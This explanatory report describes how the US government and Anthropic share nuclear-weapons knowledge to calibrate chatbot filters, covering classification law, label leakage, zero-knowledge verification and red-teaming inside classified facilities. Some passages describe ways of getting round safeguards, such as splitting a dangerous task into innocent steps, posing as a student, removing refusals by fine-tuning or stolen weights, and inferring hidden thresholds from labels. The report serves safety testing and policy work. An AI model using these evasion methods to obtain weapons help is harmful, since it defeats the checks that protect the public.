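# Sharing classified weapons knowledge with AI developers to calibrate safeguards

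## Why an AI company cannot judge weapons secrets alone

Companies that develop large AI models try to stop those models from helping people build weapons. They face an unusual difficulty with nuclear weapons because governments keep secret much of the knowledge needed to distinguish a harmless answer from a harmful one. A government can help a company tell the two apart without handing over the secrets. The main example is the partnership between Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

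A student taking a course on nuclear reactors and someone hoping to build a bomb may start by asking a chatbot the same questions, such as how a chain reaction works and why power stations use enriched uranium, because the physics is the same. The company can safely answer both at first. Neither person is likely to state their purpose, but the bomb-builder's questions will drift towards details that no course on reactors would need, and someone at the company must have decided beforehand which details those are. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* contrasts a scientist asking about reactors with a spy after weapons secrets.

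The company has access to users' conversations and controls the model. It can train the model to refuse a request, or block an answer before the user sees it. But its staff do not know which technical details would help a weapons programme overcome a real obstacle and which only sound alarming. They can learn a good deal from textbooks, but textbooks do not identify which details are dangerous.

*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, describes the same problem after a series of workshops with nuclear security experts. Without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to trace the routes to harm, design tests for dangerous abilities and set thresholds for what counts as a risk. The workshops covered only theft from civilian nuclear facilities and sabotage of them, because work on weapons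 development would have required highly classified information. Developers presumably know even less about weapon design.

The government has the opposite problem. Its weapons experts know which details matter, but they do not see what people ask Claude and cannot change how it responds. Officials working alone could write an excellent list of dangerous topics and never find out how often ordinary students touch on them. Anthropic also has to protect its users' data. When the company and the NNSA later tested a nuclear filter together, they used invented conversations instead of real ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that a spokesperson gave privacy as the reason.

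### What a filter does

Developers usually draw the line with a filter called a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. The name has nothing to do with classified information. Anthropic compares its own classifier to the spam filter in an email inbox. The company decides separately what to do with a flagged conversation. It may, for instance, block the reply or send the conversation to a reviewer.

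A filter can miss a concerning conversation, and then the model may help someone who should get no help. It can also flag a benign one, and then the chatbot may refuse to discuss a student's nuclear engineering coursework. The detection rate is the share of concerning conversations that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it flags.

Because concerning conversations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged conversations are innocent. Suppose that ten of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about a thousand innocent conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations sent to a reviewer would be concerning.

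Calibrating a filter means setting what it flags and how readily. A more sensitive filter misses fewer dangerous conversations but flags more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the company needs better risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is moving towards weapons development. The people best able to write these indicators work for the government, and rules limit what they may tell anyone.

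### What the law keeps secret

A government restricts classified information, by law or order, to people who have a clearance and a need to know it. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to receive such material, but it does not give them access to all of it. The IT Law Wiki gives three general conditions for access in the United States: eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Need to know is judged case by case. *Access to Classified Information* (1995), a presidential order published in the Federal Register, requires someone who already holds the information to determine that the recipient needs that specific information. An official could therefore refuse to show a weapon design to a fully cleared engineer at an AI company, on the ground that the engineer can build a filter without it.

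Two legal systems govern classified information in the United States. Most subjects fall under Executive Order 13526, which says information becomes classified only when an authorized official judges that disclosing it could damage national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

Nuclear weapons come under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead. The Act's category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. The National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) reports that the Energy Department interprets such data as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists,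 whoever produces it, without any official having to act. Biology has no equivalent rule. Both systems grade secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do.

Some information is controlled but unclassified, so it is not secret but only certain people may receive it. *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, an Energy Department rule, covers one such category, including some weapon design information that used to be Restricted Data. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, similarly restricts classification guides, the detailed instructions that tell reviewers what is secret. Agencies must limit even unclassified guides to people with a need to know. Few engineers at an AI company are likely to hold a clearance, so controlled but unclassified information may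 be of more practical use to the company than classified information.

### Secret and dangerous are different things

Secret information and dangerous information overlap only in part, so a company cannot simply ask the government for a list of secrets and block them. *Understanding Classification* (2012), a Department of Energy brochure for newly cleared staff, gives the places where the United States stores or once stored nuclear weapons as an example of classified information. The address of a former weapons depot would not help anyone design a bomb. The brochure also lists the design of naval reactors, which power ships and submarines.

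Much of the information that would help a weapons maker, however, is public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified. They presume that basic science, information about civilian power reactors (though not uranium enrichment technology) and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified. Almost all of the student's course is unclassified, as is a good part of what a weapons maker would have to learn first.

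Officials deliberately leave some weapons information unclassified. When they consider a new piece of information, they ask whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist, whether it is already so widely known that secrecy would discredit the classification system, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, they may not classify it. Under these criteria, a fact can be useful to a bomb-maker and still be left unclassified.

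The problem gets worse when public information is combined. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI could gather scattered public data about a nuclear facility and infer weaknesses that no single document reveals. Weapon design presents a similar problem, which an American weapons laboratory studied sixty years ago.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, the "Nth country problem" was the question of which small state would be next to design a nuclear weapon, and how hard that would be. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, decided to measure the difficulty by testing whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing of weapons work could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*).

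David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time on the Nth Country Experiment in May 1964, the year they received their doctorates. Robert Selden, an Army research associate whose thesis was on liquid helium, joined them full-time in March 1965. Dobson had never regularly attended a course in nuclear physics. The three could use anything in the open literature and ask a committee of laboratory staff for calculations and experiments, which the staff carried out using only published techniques. To prevent hints, the committee put every exchange in writing and volunteered nothing. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compare the committee to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way.

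The work took about three person-years, spread over two and a half years. In April 1967 the laboratory "tested" the finished design on paper. The experiment had succeeded, and the laboratory was free to say so, but Dobson and colleagues told their audiences that almost any further detail was Secret Restricted Data, although it all came from public sources. The released copy of Frank's report has blanks in place of the main conclusions.

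This is good evidence that people can assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking parts, and it counts against any filter that looks only for known secrets. It is weaker evidence about how easily someone could build a bomb. The rules let the designers assume that they could have any material in any shape, so they did not have to make nuclear material or solve the engineering problems. Two laboratory physicists who reviewed the design also thought the team was too confident about the yield it predicted. A chatbot filter restricts only knowledge, whereas the Frontier Model Forum regards access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck for an attacker. It concludes that stronger protection of facilities may deserve more attention than the abilities of AI models.

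Still, looking back, the designers thought that coming up with the right questions had been a major part of the problem. Unlike a library, a capable AI model can suggest the next question, even to someone with much less training than the designers, three physicists with doctorates.

### Why a company cannot find the line by itself

If an AI company hired physicists to work out from public sources which details matter, and trained a filter on the results, its team would be producing the same kind of material as the Livermore physicists, but without their clearances or secure laboratory. The Livermore physicists needed both because the law treated their own notebooks as secret.

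Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes two cases in which the government treated outsiders' work on nuclear weapons as secret. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and open sources. It argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that had never been disclosed together, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson think an AI model's output could count as Restricted Data by the same reasoning.

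The reach of the "born secret" doctrine is less certain than its name suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. A company that discovered something sensitive might not know for some time whether it was classified, and few companies would want to test the law.

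The company also cannot draw up its own list of worrying details and ask a friendly weapons scientist to mark the correct ones. The same regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or secret status of such information in the open literature. The Department of Energy tells its staff that the presence of a secret in the public domain is itself classified. At Livermore, Dobson and Selden kept a record of stray remarks by colleagues, most of them trivial, and noted that the same words from someone who knew nothing about weapons would not have counted as a possible leak. An expert's confirmation turns a guess into a fact, and a filter built on expert advice contains many such confirmations.

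The two sides therefore need a formal arrangement in which officials decide who needs to know what and put the guidance into a form they can legally share, and experts with clearances test the model. The company then has to build a filter from the guidance, and the government has to check it without seeing users' conversations. Both then have to keep the filter up to date as the models change.

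## Deciding who needs to know and what can be handed over

Before officials share anything with an AI company, they face what looks like a paradox. It rests on three premises:

- An accurate line between safe and dangerous conversations requires hazardous knowledge.
- Each new holder of that knowledge adds to the risk of a leak.
- The people and systems that apply the line to millions of conversations do not hold the knowledge.

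Officials have some room to help an AI company set accurate safeguards without spreading classified weapons knowledge widely. It is only partly true that the company's safeguards will block the wrong things if officials withhold the knowledge, or that sharing it will spread it to many more people and machines.

### Recognising danger takes less knowledge than building a weapon

A person can recognise a dangerous subject without being able to work in it. An airport screener learns what a detonator looks like on an X-ray without learning to make one.

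The US government's own secrecy system relies on this difference. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, trained reviewers called derivative classifiers decide whether a document contains nuclear secrets, usually by comparing it with a classification guide written by other officials. An AI company with a list of risk indicators is in a similar position to these reviewers.

The regulations also provide for cases where matching is not enough. Reviewers may work only in subjects they know, and they retrain every two years. If no guidance covers a document, the question goes to the Energy Department's Office of Classification, and everyone must treat the document as at least Secret until the office answers. Agencies also check a sample of reviewers' decisions for accuracy. Similarly, someone has to rule on conversations that a filter's list does not cover, and someone has to check the filter's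 decisions. Both tasks require knowledge that the list leaves out.

The company needs such people mainly to find conversations the filter should have flagged but missed. Its own staff can usually recognize a false positive, such as a flagged question about nuclear news. Misses are much harder for them to spot, because an employee who does not know that a particular detail matters can read the whole exchange and see nothing wrong. A company working alone would probably correct the false positives it could see and leave the misses, so its filter would become more permissive over time.

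### A filter can hold secrets too

The risk of sharing classified knowledge with someone new depends on what they receive. A stolen list of worrying topics would do less harm than a stolen weapon design, though the thief could still use it to decide where to look.

Machines as well as people can hold classified knowledge. Language models can memorise and later reproduce parts of their training text. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) and *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) both describe this risk for models specialised on sensitive data, such as patient records. A filter that returns only a label cannot recite its training text as a chatbot might, but the company still has the filter's file, which was shaped by the government's list, along with its training examples and backups. If the list is controlled, the company should control all of these too.

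The US military is considering a more extreme case, in which AI companies would train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would rarely have access to it, and only with a clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the resulting models as separate versions for military use. A filter for a public chatbot could not be confined to such data centres, because it has to run where the public's conversations are processed. In ISOO (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office gave federal agencies guidance on handling classified and controlled unclassified information with AI systems, but a company that holds a government's indicators is in a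 different position.

The remaining premise is that the people who apply the line lack the classified knowledge. This is true under the current arrangement, but the government and the company can change that by giving some of the company's staff security clearances or by taking the model to people who already know the secrets. Even then, some information has to go back to the company so that it can improve its safeguards.

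### How much a yes or no gives away

A single label, "concerning" or "benign", seems to reveal almost nothing. A series of them can reveal a great deal.

Suppose officials could rank the technical detail in a conversation on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and they regard level 637 and above as concerning. They will not disclose this threshold, but they agree to label examples. The company submits an example at level 500, and officials label it benign, which rules out the lower half of the scale. They then label an example at 750 concerning, one at 625 benign and one at 688 concerning, so the threshold must lie between 626 and 688. Each label roughly halves the remaining range. Ten labels are enough to reveal the exact threshold, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possibilities. In general, a scale with N levels takes about log<sub>2</sub> N well-chosen labels,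 so a scale of a million levels would take twenty.

The choice of examples matters more than the number. Ten examples picked at random would, on average, narrow the line's position to a range of about 180 levels, while ten from the two ends of the scale would reveal very little. Officials therefore give away less if they choose the examples themselves or label only clear cases. The NNSA checked the labels on Anthropic's invented conversations, which Anthropic described as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. Labels on such cases disclose little about where the line lies, so they are also weak evidence of how well a filter works close to it.

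The labels that would make the filter most precise also disclose the most about where officials draw the line, which is the hardest part of the paradox to escape. A company with a perfectly accurate filter in effect knows where the line is, though not the information beyond it. Learning that officials start to worry at level 637 does not reveal the contents of level 638. But it does show which details are worth pursuing, and with nuclear weapons that can itself be secret.

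Officials can reduce the damage by sharing a line that deliberately differs from the real one. If they label everything from level 550 upwards as concerning, the company can work out the number 550 from ten labels, but it will learn only that the sensitive material starts at or above that level. The filter will also flag people asking harmless questions about levels 550 to 636. The government already releases some nuclear facts in a similarly imprecise form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that the yield range of a US nuclear test, such as "less than 20 kilotons", is unclassified and that the specific yields of weapons are secret.

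### Silence and confirmation

The Department of Energy has long had to manage what its staff's answers could reveal. Under its "no comment" policy, staff may neither confirm nor deny classified information that appears in public. *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) treats even a remark that would only help an outsider find such information as a "comment". Staff may discuss a classified subject as part of their job if they know that the specific information is unclassified.

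Labeling a test conversation can come close to commenting on the claims in it. If the conversation contains a technical claim and an official marks it "concerning", the company may conclude that the claim is true or that it is secret. Officials can weaken that inference by defining "concerning" broadly, so that it covers mistaken claims about weapon design as well as correct ones, and open information as well as classified. The company would then learn something from a label about the direction of the conversation, but much less about the facts in it.

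The bulletin also warns that selective use of "no comment" can confirm a secret. If an official answers nine questions and declines the tenth, the refusal suggests that the tenth answer is classified. The Department of Energy therefore suggests that staff decline all questions of the same type, such as all questions about yields. A filter should likewise block a good deal of unclassified material, so that a refusal does not reveal what is classified. A filter that blocks too much, however, would also block the student's coursework.

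### When harmless facts add up

Officials cannot clear a list of indicators just by checking each line, because unclassified facts can become classified when someone puts them together. In a 2005 newsletter for its classification staff, the Department of Energy distinguished two ways this happens. In an association, a few facts, usually two, combine into a classified statement. For example, a material's nickname might be harmless until someone connects it with a particular weapon. In a compilation, many unclassified items become sensitive through their selection, arrangement or completeness.

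The newsletter's example of a compilation is a series of freedom of information requests listed beside the government's responses. A set of test conversations with official labels is similar. Each question and answer may be harmless on its own, but the whole set shows where the government's concerns begin and end.

Somebody therefore has to review the whole list and the whole set of labelled cases, and review them again whenever either side adds to them. The reviewer who clears individual documents often cannot do this, because under the Code of Federal Regulations only the head of the Office of Classification may decide that a compilation of Restricted Data is classified, unless a guide already covers it. An AI company could also accidentally create a new compilation by adding its own research to the government's list, so it would need to know whom to ask first.

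### Five ways to share

The two sides can share what they know in at least five ways, which differ mainly in what moves between them.

| Form of sharing | What the company learns | How precise the line can be | How errors come to light | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model goes to the secret-holders | The findings that officials choose to report | Testers can use real secrets, but the company sees only a summary | Cleared testers find them in the version they test | Hints in the findings |
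| The company receives risk indicators | Which topics and details worry officials | As fine as the list that officials can release | The company sees false positives but not gaps in the list | The list itself, and what its selection implies |
| The government labels test cases | A yes or no on each case | Finer with every label near the line | The company compares the filter's labels with the official ones | Up to one yes-or-no answer's worth of information per label |
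| The government clears company staff | A few employees learn secrets | Potentially as fine as the government's own | Cleared staff recognise them directly | Whatever those staff say or build |
| The government returns only a verdict or threshold | Pass or fail, or a number | Exact for the government, blunt for the company | The government finds them, and the company has to guess the cause | Little from one verdict, more from a series |

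Officials can test a model without sending secrets to its developer if the model is brought into a classified facility. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in a top secret environment. Inside such a facility, officials can ask the model questions that they could never send to a company. They can then safely report that the model gave a dangerous answer, but this is hard to act on without knowing the answer, and a report that includes it may be classified. The test also covers only one version of the model and does nothing by itself to monitor users.

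Risk indicators fill that gap, because the company can build a filter from them and run it on real conversations. Anthropic's nuclear filter is based on a list that the NNSA wrote at a level it could share. Writing such a list is delicate, because one that contained only the truly sensitive details would point to the secrets. For the same reason, under the no-comment bulletin, cleared staff may collect public articles about nuclear weapons, but they must not limit the collection to articles that contain classified information. Officials therefore have to include other material in the list, which makes the filter less precise.

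The Code of Federal Regulations recommends that officials who want to release as much of a document as possible move the secret parts into a classified addendum. Similarly, the NNSA could give a company the shareable part of a list and keep the rest for testing.

Labelled test cases can expose gaps that the company would otherwise miss, because a mismatch with the official label shows that something is missing, without necessarily revealing what. Officials could limit the leakage further by running a copy of the filter in their own facility on cases from the classified part of the list and returning only the overall score. The company would then know how well its filter worked on material it had never seen, but would have fewer clues about how to improve it.

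Clearing the company's staff is more useful for understanding test results than for building the filter. A cleared engineer could recognize why a conversation the filter missed was dangerous and discuss it in detail with the NNSA, but could not explain the reasons to uncleared colleagues. The regulations allow a contractor's employee to serve as a derivative classifier, so a company under contract might have someone in-house who could decide whether a document is classified. The regulations also define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information. A filter trained directly on secrets might meet that definition, and the company could not then run it on the open internet.

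A pass-or-fail verdict with no explanation works for a decision with two outcomes, such as whether a company may release a model. In 2026, the US government kept its threshold for cyber abilities secret this way. A verdict is much less useful for building a filter, because a company that fails can't tell whether it missed one topic or twenty. Announcing the threshold would help the company more, but would also show everyone how far they could go without crossing it.

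Anthropic and the NNSA combined the first three of these forms, which seems right for a filter on a public chatbot. This combination also makes it easier for officials to judge who needs to know what, because they can ask what each job requires. The engineers who train the filter need the indicators and the labelled cases. An employee who reads flagged conversations needs to know what a flag means and whom to consult. An executive who decides whether to release the model needs only the verdict.

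### Checking a warhead without seeing it

In each of these arrangements, one side has to trust the other with something. Researchers in other fields have looked for ways to check a claim without revealing anything else, and arms control is one of the clearest examples of why this is needed. Inspectors who oversee the dismantling of nuclear warheads need to know that the warheads are real, but their hosts cannot let them see the design. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, call this a paradox because the inspectors must become highly confident about an object while learning nothing about it.

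Earlier proposals used an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead, hides the data and shows only a green or red light. This is similar to a government returning only a verdict. Because the device records the secrets, the host has to worry that the inspectors will get at them. The inspectors also have to worry that the host has rigged the light.

A zero-knowledge protocol avoids recording the secret at all. The term comes from cryptography and describes a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything more. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain the idea with marbles. A host has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number:

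1. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair hold the same large, random number of marbles.
2. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts them. If each pair matches, the tenth probably does too.
3. The host pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. The inspector counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

If the last two buckets held 4,812 marbles each and each bag held 30, the inspector would count 4,842 in both buckets. The inspector doesn't know the starting number, so he or she can't subtract it to find how many marbles were in each bag. A host who had made one pair of buckets uneven would escape detection only if the inspector happened to leave that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance.

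For a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles. The host fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors, which would normally produce an image like an X-ray. But the host has secretly preloaded the detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. A genuine warhead fills in the negative and leaves a flat, uninformative picture, while a fake leaves visible differences.

The host could still cheat by preparing a special negative to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns one of two preloaded arrays to the test object and the other to a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A cheating host must guess the assignment correctly every time, and the chance of doing so for five rounds is one in 32. This is consistent with the 95% confidence given in Glaser's (2015) Los Alamos presentation. In computer simulations of an earlier version, Glaser and colleagues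 could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified weapon core. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information.

The method works because there is a reference warhead to compare with. Without one, the two sides would have to agree on a few unclassified properties to check, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows which forms of cheating the inspectors will miss. A list of risk indicators is more like these agreed properties than a reference warhead, because there is no standard dangerous conversation to compare others with.

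### Searching a list that nobody can read

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem more like the AI developer's. They need to refuse orders for dangerous sequences, but a public list of those sequences would help people who want to cause harm. Their customers also want to keep their designs private. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that compares orders with a hidden list.

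SecureDNA uses a hash, a calculation that turns a piece of data into a string of characters. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. The company making the DNA cuts an order into short pieces, and the system compares their hashes with the hashes of dangerous pieces. An ordinary hash would not protect short pieces, because someone could hash every possible piece and look for matches. The calculation therefore requires a secret key, which the designers divided among several servers so that no single operator has it. The DNA company disguises each piece before sending it to these servers, and removes the disguise after the servers have applied the key.

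Each party learns very little. The key servers' operators cannot read the order, the database operator holds only hashes, and the DNA company finds out whether its order matches. Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" needs to know the full list in readable form, since scientists can add a new hazard without showing it to the people who run the system. They tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA that providers had made for customers. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to the hazards they matched.

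Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that even here, secrecy depends on limiting the number of queries as well as on mathematics. They found a weakness in those limits, which a later version fixed. The SecureDNA team told them that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues disagreed. They also describe a curator who fills the readable database, so in practice somebody may still have to hold the knowledge.

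### Marking an exam without the answers

Hashes can also help test what an AI model knows. Developers usually test models with published questions and answers, but a published exam on biological weapons would serve as a handbook. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing the questions with hashed answers. Experts write questions, answer one another's, and hash all the answers. An auditor, who never sees the answers in readable form, keeps the questions on which the hashes agree. A developer can then hash its model's answers and count the matches without learning any answer the model doesn't know.

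Hashing the answers works only for questions with an obscure but unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. If the answer is yes or no, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Bricman suggests slowing the calculation to about one hash a minute on an ordinary processor core, so that guessing takes longer. Reporting only the total score would still leak answers, since someone could change one answer and see whether the total went down. Officials who return repeated scores on a company's filter should expect a similar leak.

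Two further objections apply to nuclear weapons. The questions would be public, and the Livermore physicists thought finding the right questions had been a major part of their work. If a weapons laboratory supplied the answers, every match would confirm a correct guess, which the no-comment policy is meant to prevent.

### Why conversation is harder to match

SecureDNA and hashed exams both depend on exact matching. Changing a few characters of an answer produces a completely different hash, so two answers with the same meaning match only if their wording is identical. Exact matching suits DNA better because DNA has a four-letter alphabet, and SecureDNA's designers could calculate many harmful variants of a sequence in advance and add them to the list. Nobody can list all the ways of asking a question in English, let alone in every other language a chatbot understands.

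Context makes the problem harder, because a sentence that would be harmless in a student's essay may be worrying after twenty questions about a particular component. As with a compilation of documents, the whole conversation may be dangerous even if no single message matches anything on a list. Stronger cryptography would not help. Glaser and colleagues note that any mathematical proof can be turned into a zero-knowledge proof, but someone first has to state precisely what is being proved, and nobody has a precise definition of a dangerous conversation.

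An AI company and a government could still use some features of these systems. SecureDNA gives the DNA company a signed, dated record that it screened an order against a particular version of the list. An AI company might use similar records to show that it was running the agreed version of a filter, without handing over any conversations. Officials could also copy the limit on queries by deciding in advance how many labels they will give on each subject. But judging what a conversation means still takes either a person who knows the secrets or a filter that such a person has checked. So far, the practical way to give those people access to an AI model has been to bring it into the facility where they work.

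## Testing a model inside a classified facility

Weapons experts in a classified facility can put a real secret into a question and check the model's answer against data that no AI company has seen. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models this way in 2024.

### The first tests

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately trying to get harmful help from them. Axios reported that the pilot programme would run until February 2025. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the public was already using it when NNSA staff tested it. The findings came too late to affect that release, but they could still improve the safeguards on it and later models.

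Anthropic has given two starting dates for the partnership. In August 2025 it wrote that it had partnered with the NNSA "last April", which must mean April 2024 because Axios had already reported the tests in November of that year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model, dates the "formal partnership" to February 2024. The best reading is that the two sides reached an agreement in February and started testing in April, which would make both dates right. Two months is a plausible time for getting a commercial model into a top secret environment.

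The red-teaming went on for about a year before the two sides began to develop safeguards together. The partnership continued after the change of president in January 2025, though Axios had been unsure it would. Anthropic still described it as active in February 2026.

### The orders of October 2024

While the pilot was running, the White House tried to make such tests routine. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, specified which dangers government agencies had to test AI models for. The White House rescinded it in June 2026, but its orders still give a good idea of what a nuclear testing programme needs.

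Section 3.3(f) gave the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" a way of testing quickly whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. (Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The programme was to have:

- computing facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and classified information about threats;
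- automated tests, with regular updates;
- an interface through which people could red-team a model;
- the technical and legal means to move models into the facilities quickly and securely, whether they belonged to the government or a company or had weights that anyone could download.

The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, and the Anthropic pilot was due to finish that month. The department had to complete its first evaluations of a leading model by 22 April, and within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model "at an appropriate classification level". The 30 days therefore excluded the time lawyers and engineers spent getting the model into the facility, which could easily be longer than the test.

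By 21 July, and every year after that, the department also had to send the President an assessment. It would summarise the findings on each model, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. That action could include steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The drafters evidently thought a test might reveal a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

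The memorandum assigned the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to lead unclassified tests for most dangers, but it put the Energy Department in the lead on nuclear risk. For biology, it asked only for a plan and a pilot project for classified tests. The memorandum described the government's safety testing as voluntary, so a company could decline to hand over its model.

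### Bringing the model in

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Most people use a model by sending questions over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company operates. Officials cannot send secret questions to those servers, so they have to run a copy of the model inside the classified facility.

The company then has to protect the model's weights. Someone who copied them could run Claude without Anthropic's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. NSM-25 warned that foreign states almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI technology, through means including insiders and espionage. The company and the government would therefore have to agree on who may copy the weights, who may only ask the model questions, and what happens to the weights after the test.

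A cloud company can make this easier by running the model on a classified network, so that officials can use it without holding the weights. The developer and the government then have to trust the cloud company as well as each other. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

The government's secrets are easier to protect in one respect, because a model's weights do not change when it answers a question. Claude would not learn a secret merely because a tester typed it in. But the system may keep the question and answer in its logs and temporary files, and testers will write their own notes. All of these must stay inside the facility, as must any answer that contains Restricted Data, even if the question was harmless.

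The safest arrangement is to send a copy of the model into the facility and never take it out. Anthropic has the original and does not need the copy back, so the NNSA can keep or destroy it. Keeping the copy inside matters most if testers have trained it on classified information.

### What the testers do

Automated tests are the quickest way to start. Software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results, so testers can repeat the same test on each new version. Restricted Data lets testers check whether a technical answer is correct. Classified information about threats helps them judge whether anyone would need that answer, since a correct answer to a problem that no weapons programme has would do little harm.

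Anthropic distinguishes between tests that can rule a danger out and tests that can rule it in. If a model fails fairly easy tasks that a dangerous ability would require, testers can conclude that it lacks that ability. If it passes, they only know that they need a harder test. For this reason, by February 2026 Anthropic's automated tests for the most advanced biological threats could no longer rule much out. Nuclear tests will presumably become less useful in the same way, which is a good reason for NSM-25 to require regular updates.

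Cleared experts can red-team the model in long conversations. They can change the subject, pretend to be a student, break a dangerous task into innocent-looking steps, or ask the model to correct a mistake. An expert may also notice that the model has supplied a missing idea that no fixed test covered.

Experts do not always agree on how much a model helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a red-teaming exercise on chemical and biological weapons in which reviewers scored the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. If only one expert reviewed a model's answers about nuclear weapons, the result could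 depend heavily on who that expert was.

Expert testers may also get more out of a model than a novice would. In the same exercise, people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. If a nuclear weapons designer gets a workable answer from Claude, a student still might not be able to. The NNSA could measure the difference by asking people with no weapons training to attempt a task with the model's help and having cleared experts judge the results, much as the Livermore laboratory did with its three physicists. The novices' work might well be classified, as the physicists' was, so they too would have to work in a secure facility.

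### Testing a model without its refusals

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests. If an expert asks Claude for help with a weapon and Claude refuses, the expert learns about the refusal but not about what Claude knows. Someone who gets around the refusal, or steals the weights and removes the safeguards, may get a very different answer.

NSM-25 called for testing models both largely as they were and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve their performance. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples. Testers can use it to make a model stop refusing requests or get better at a particular subject.

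Anthropic does something similar in its own tests by using "helpful-only" versions, which were never trained to refuse harmful requests or have had that training removed. Anthropic found that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused biological tasks or did them badly, although it did not think this changed its conclusions. A low score may therefore not mean that the model was unable to help.

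Tests of an ordinary model show how well its safeguards work, and tests of a modified one show how much damage their failure could do. If the ordinary model refuses all of the testers' requests and the modified model gives expert help with half of them, the safeguards are working, but their failure could do serious damage. A company that hears only about the refusals could easily underestimate that danger. If neither version can help, a weak safeguard matters much less.

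### The tested model and the released one

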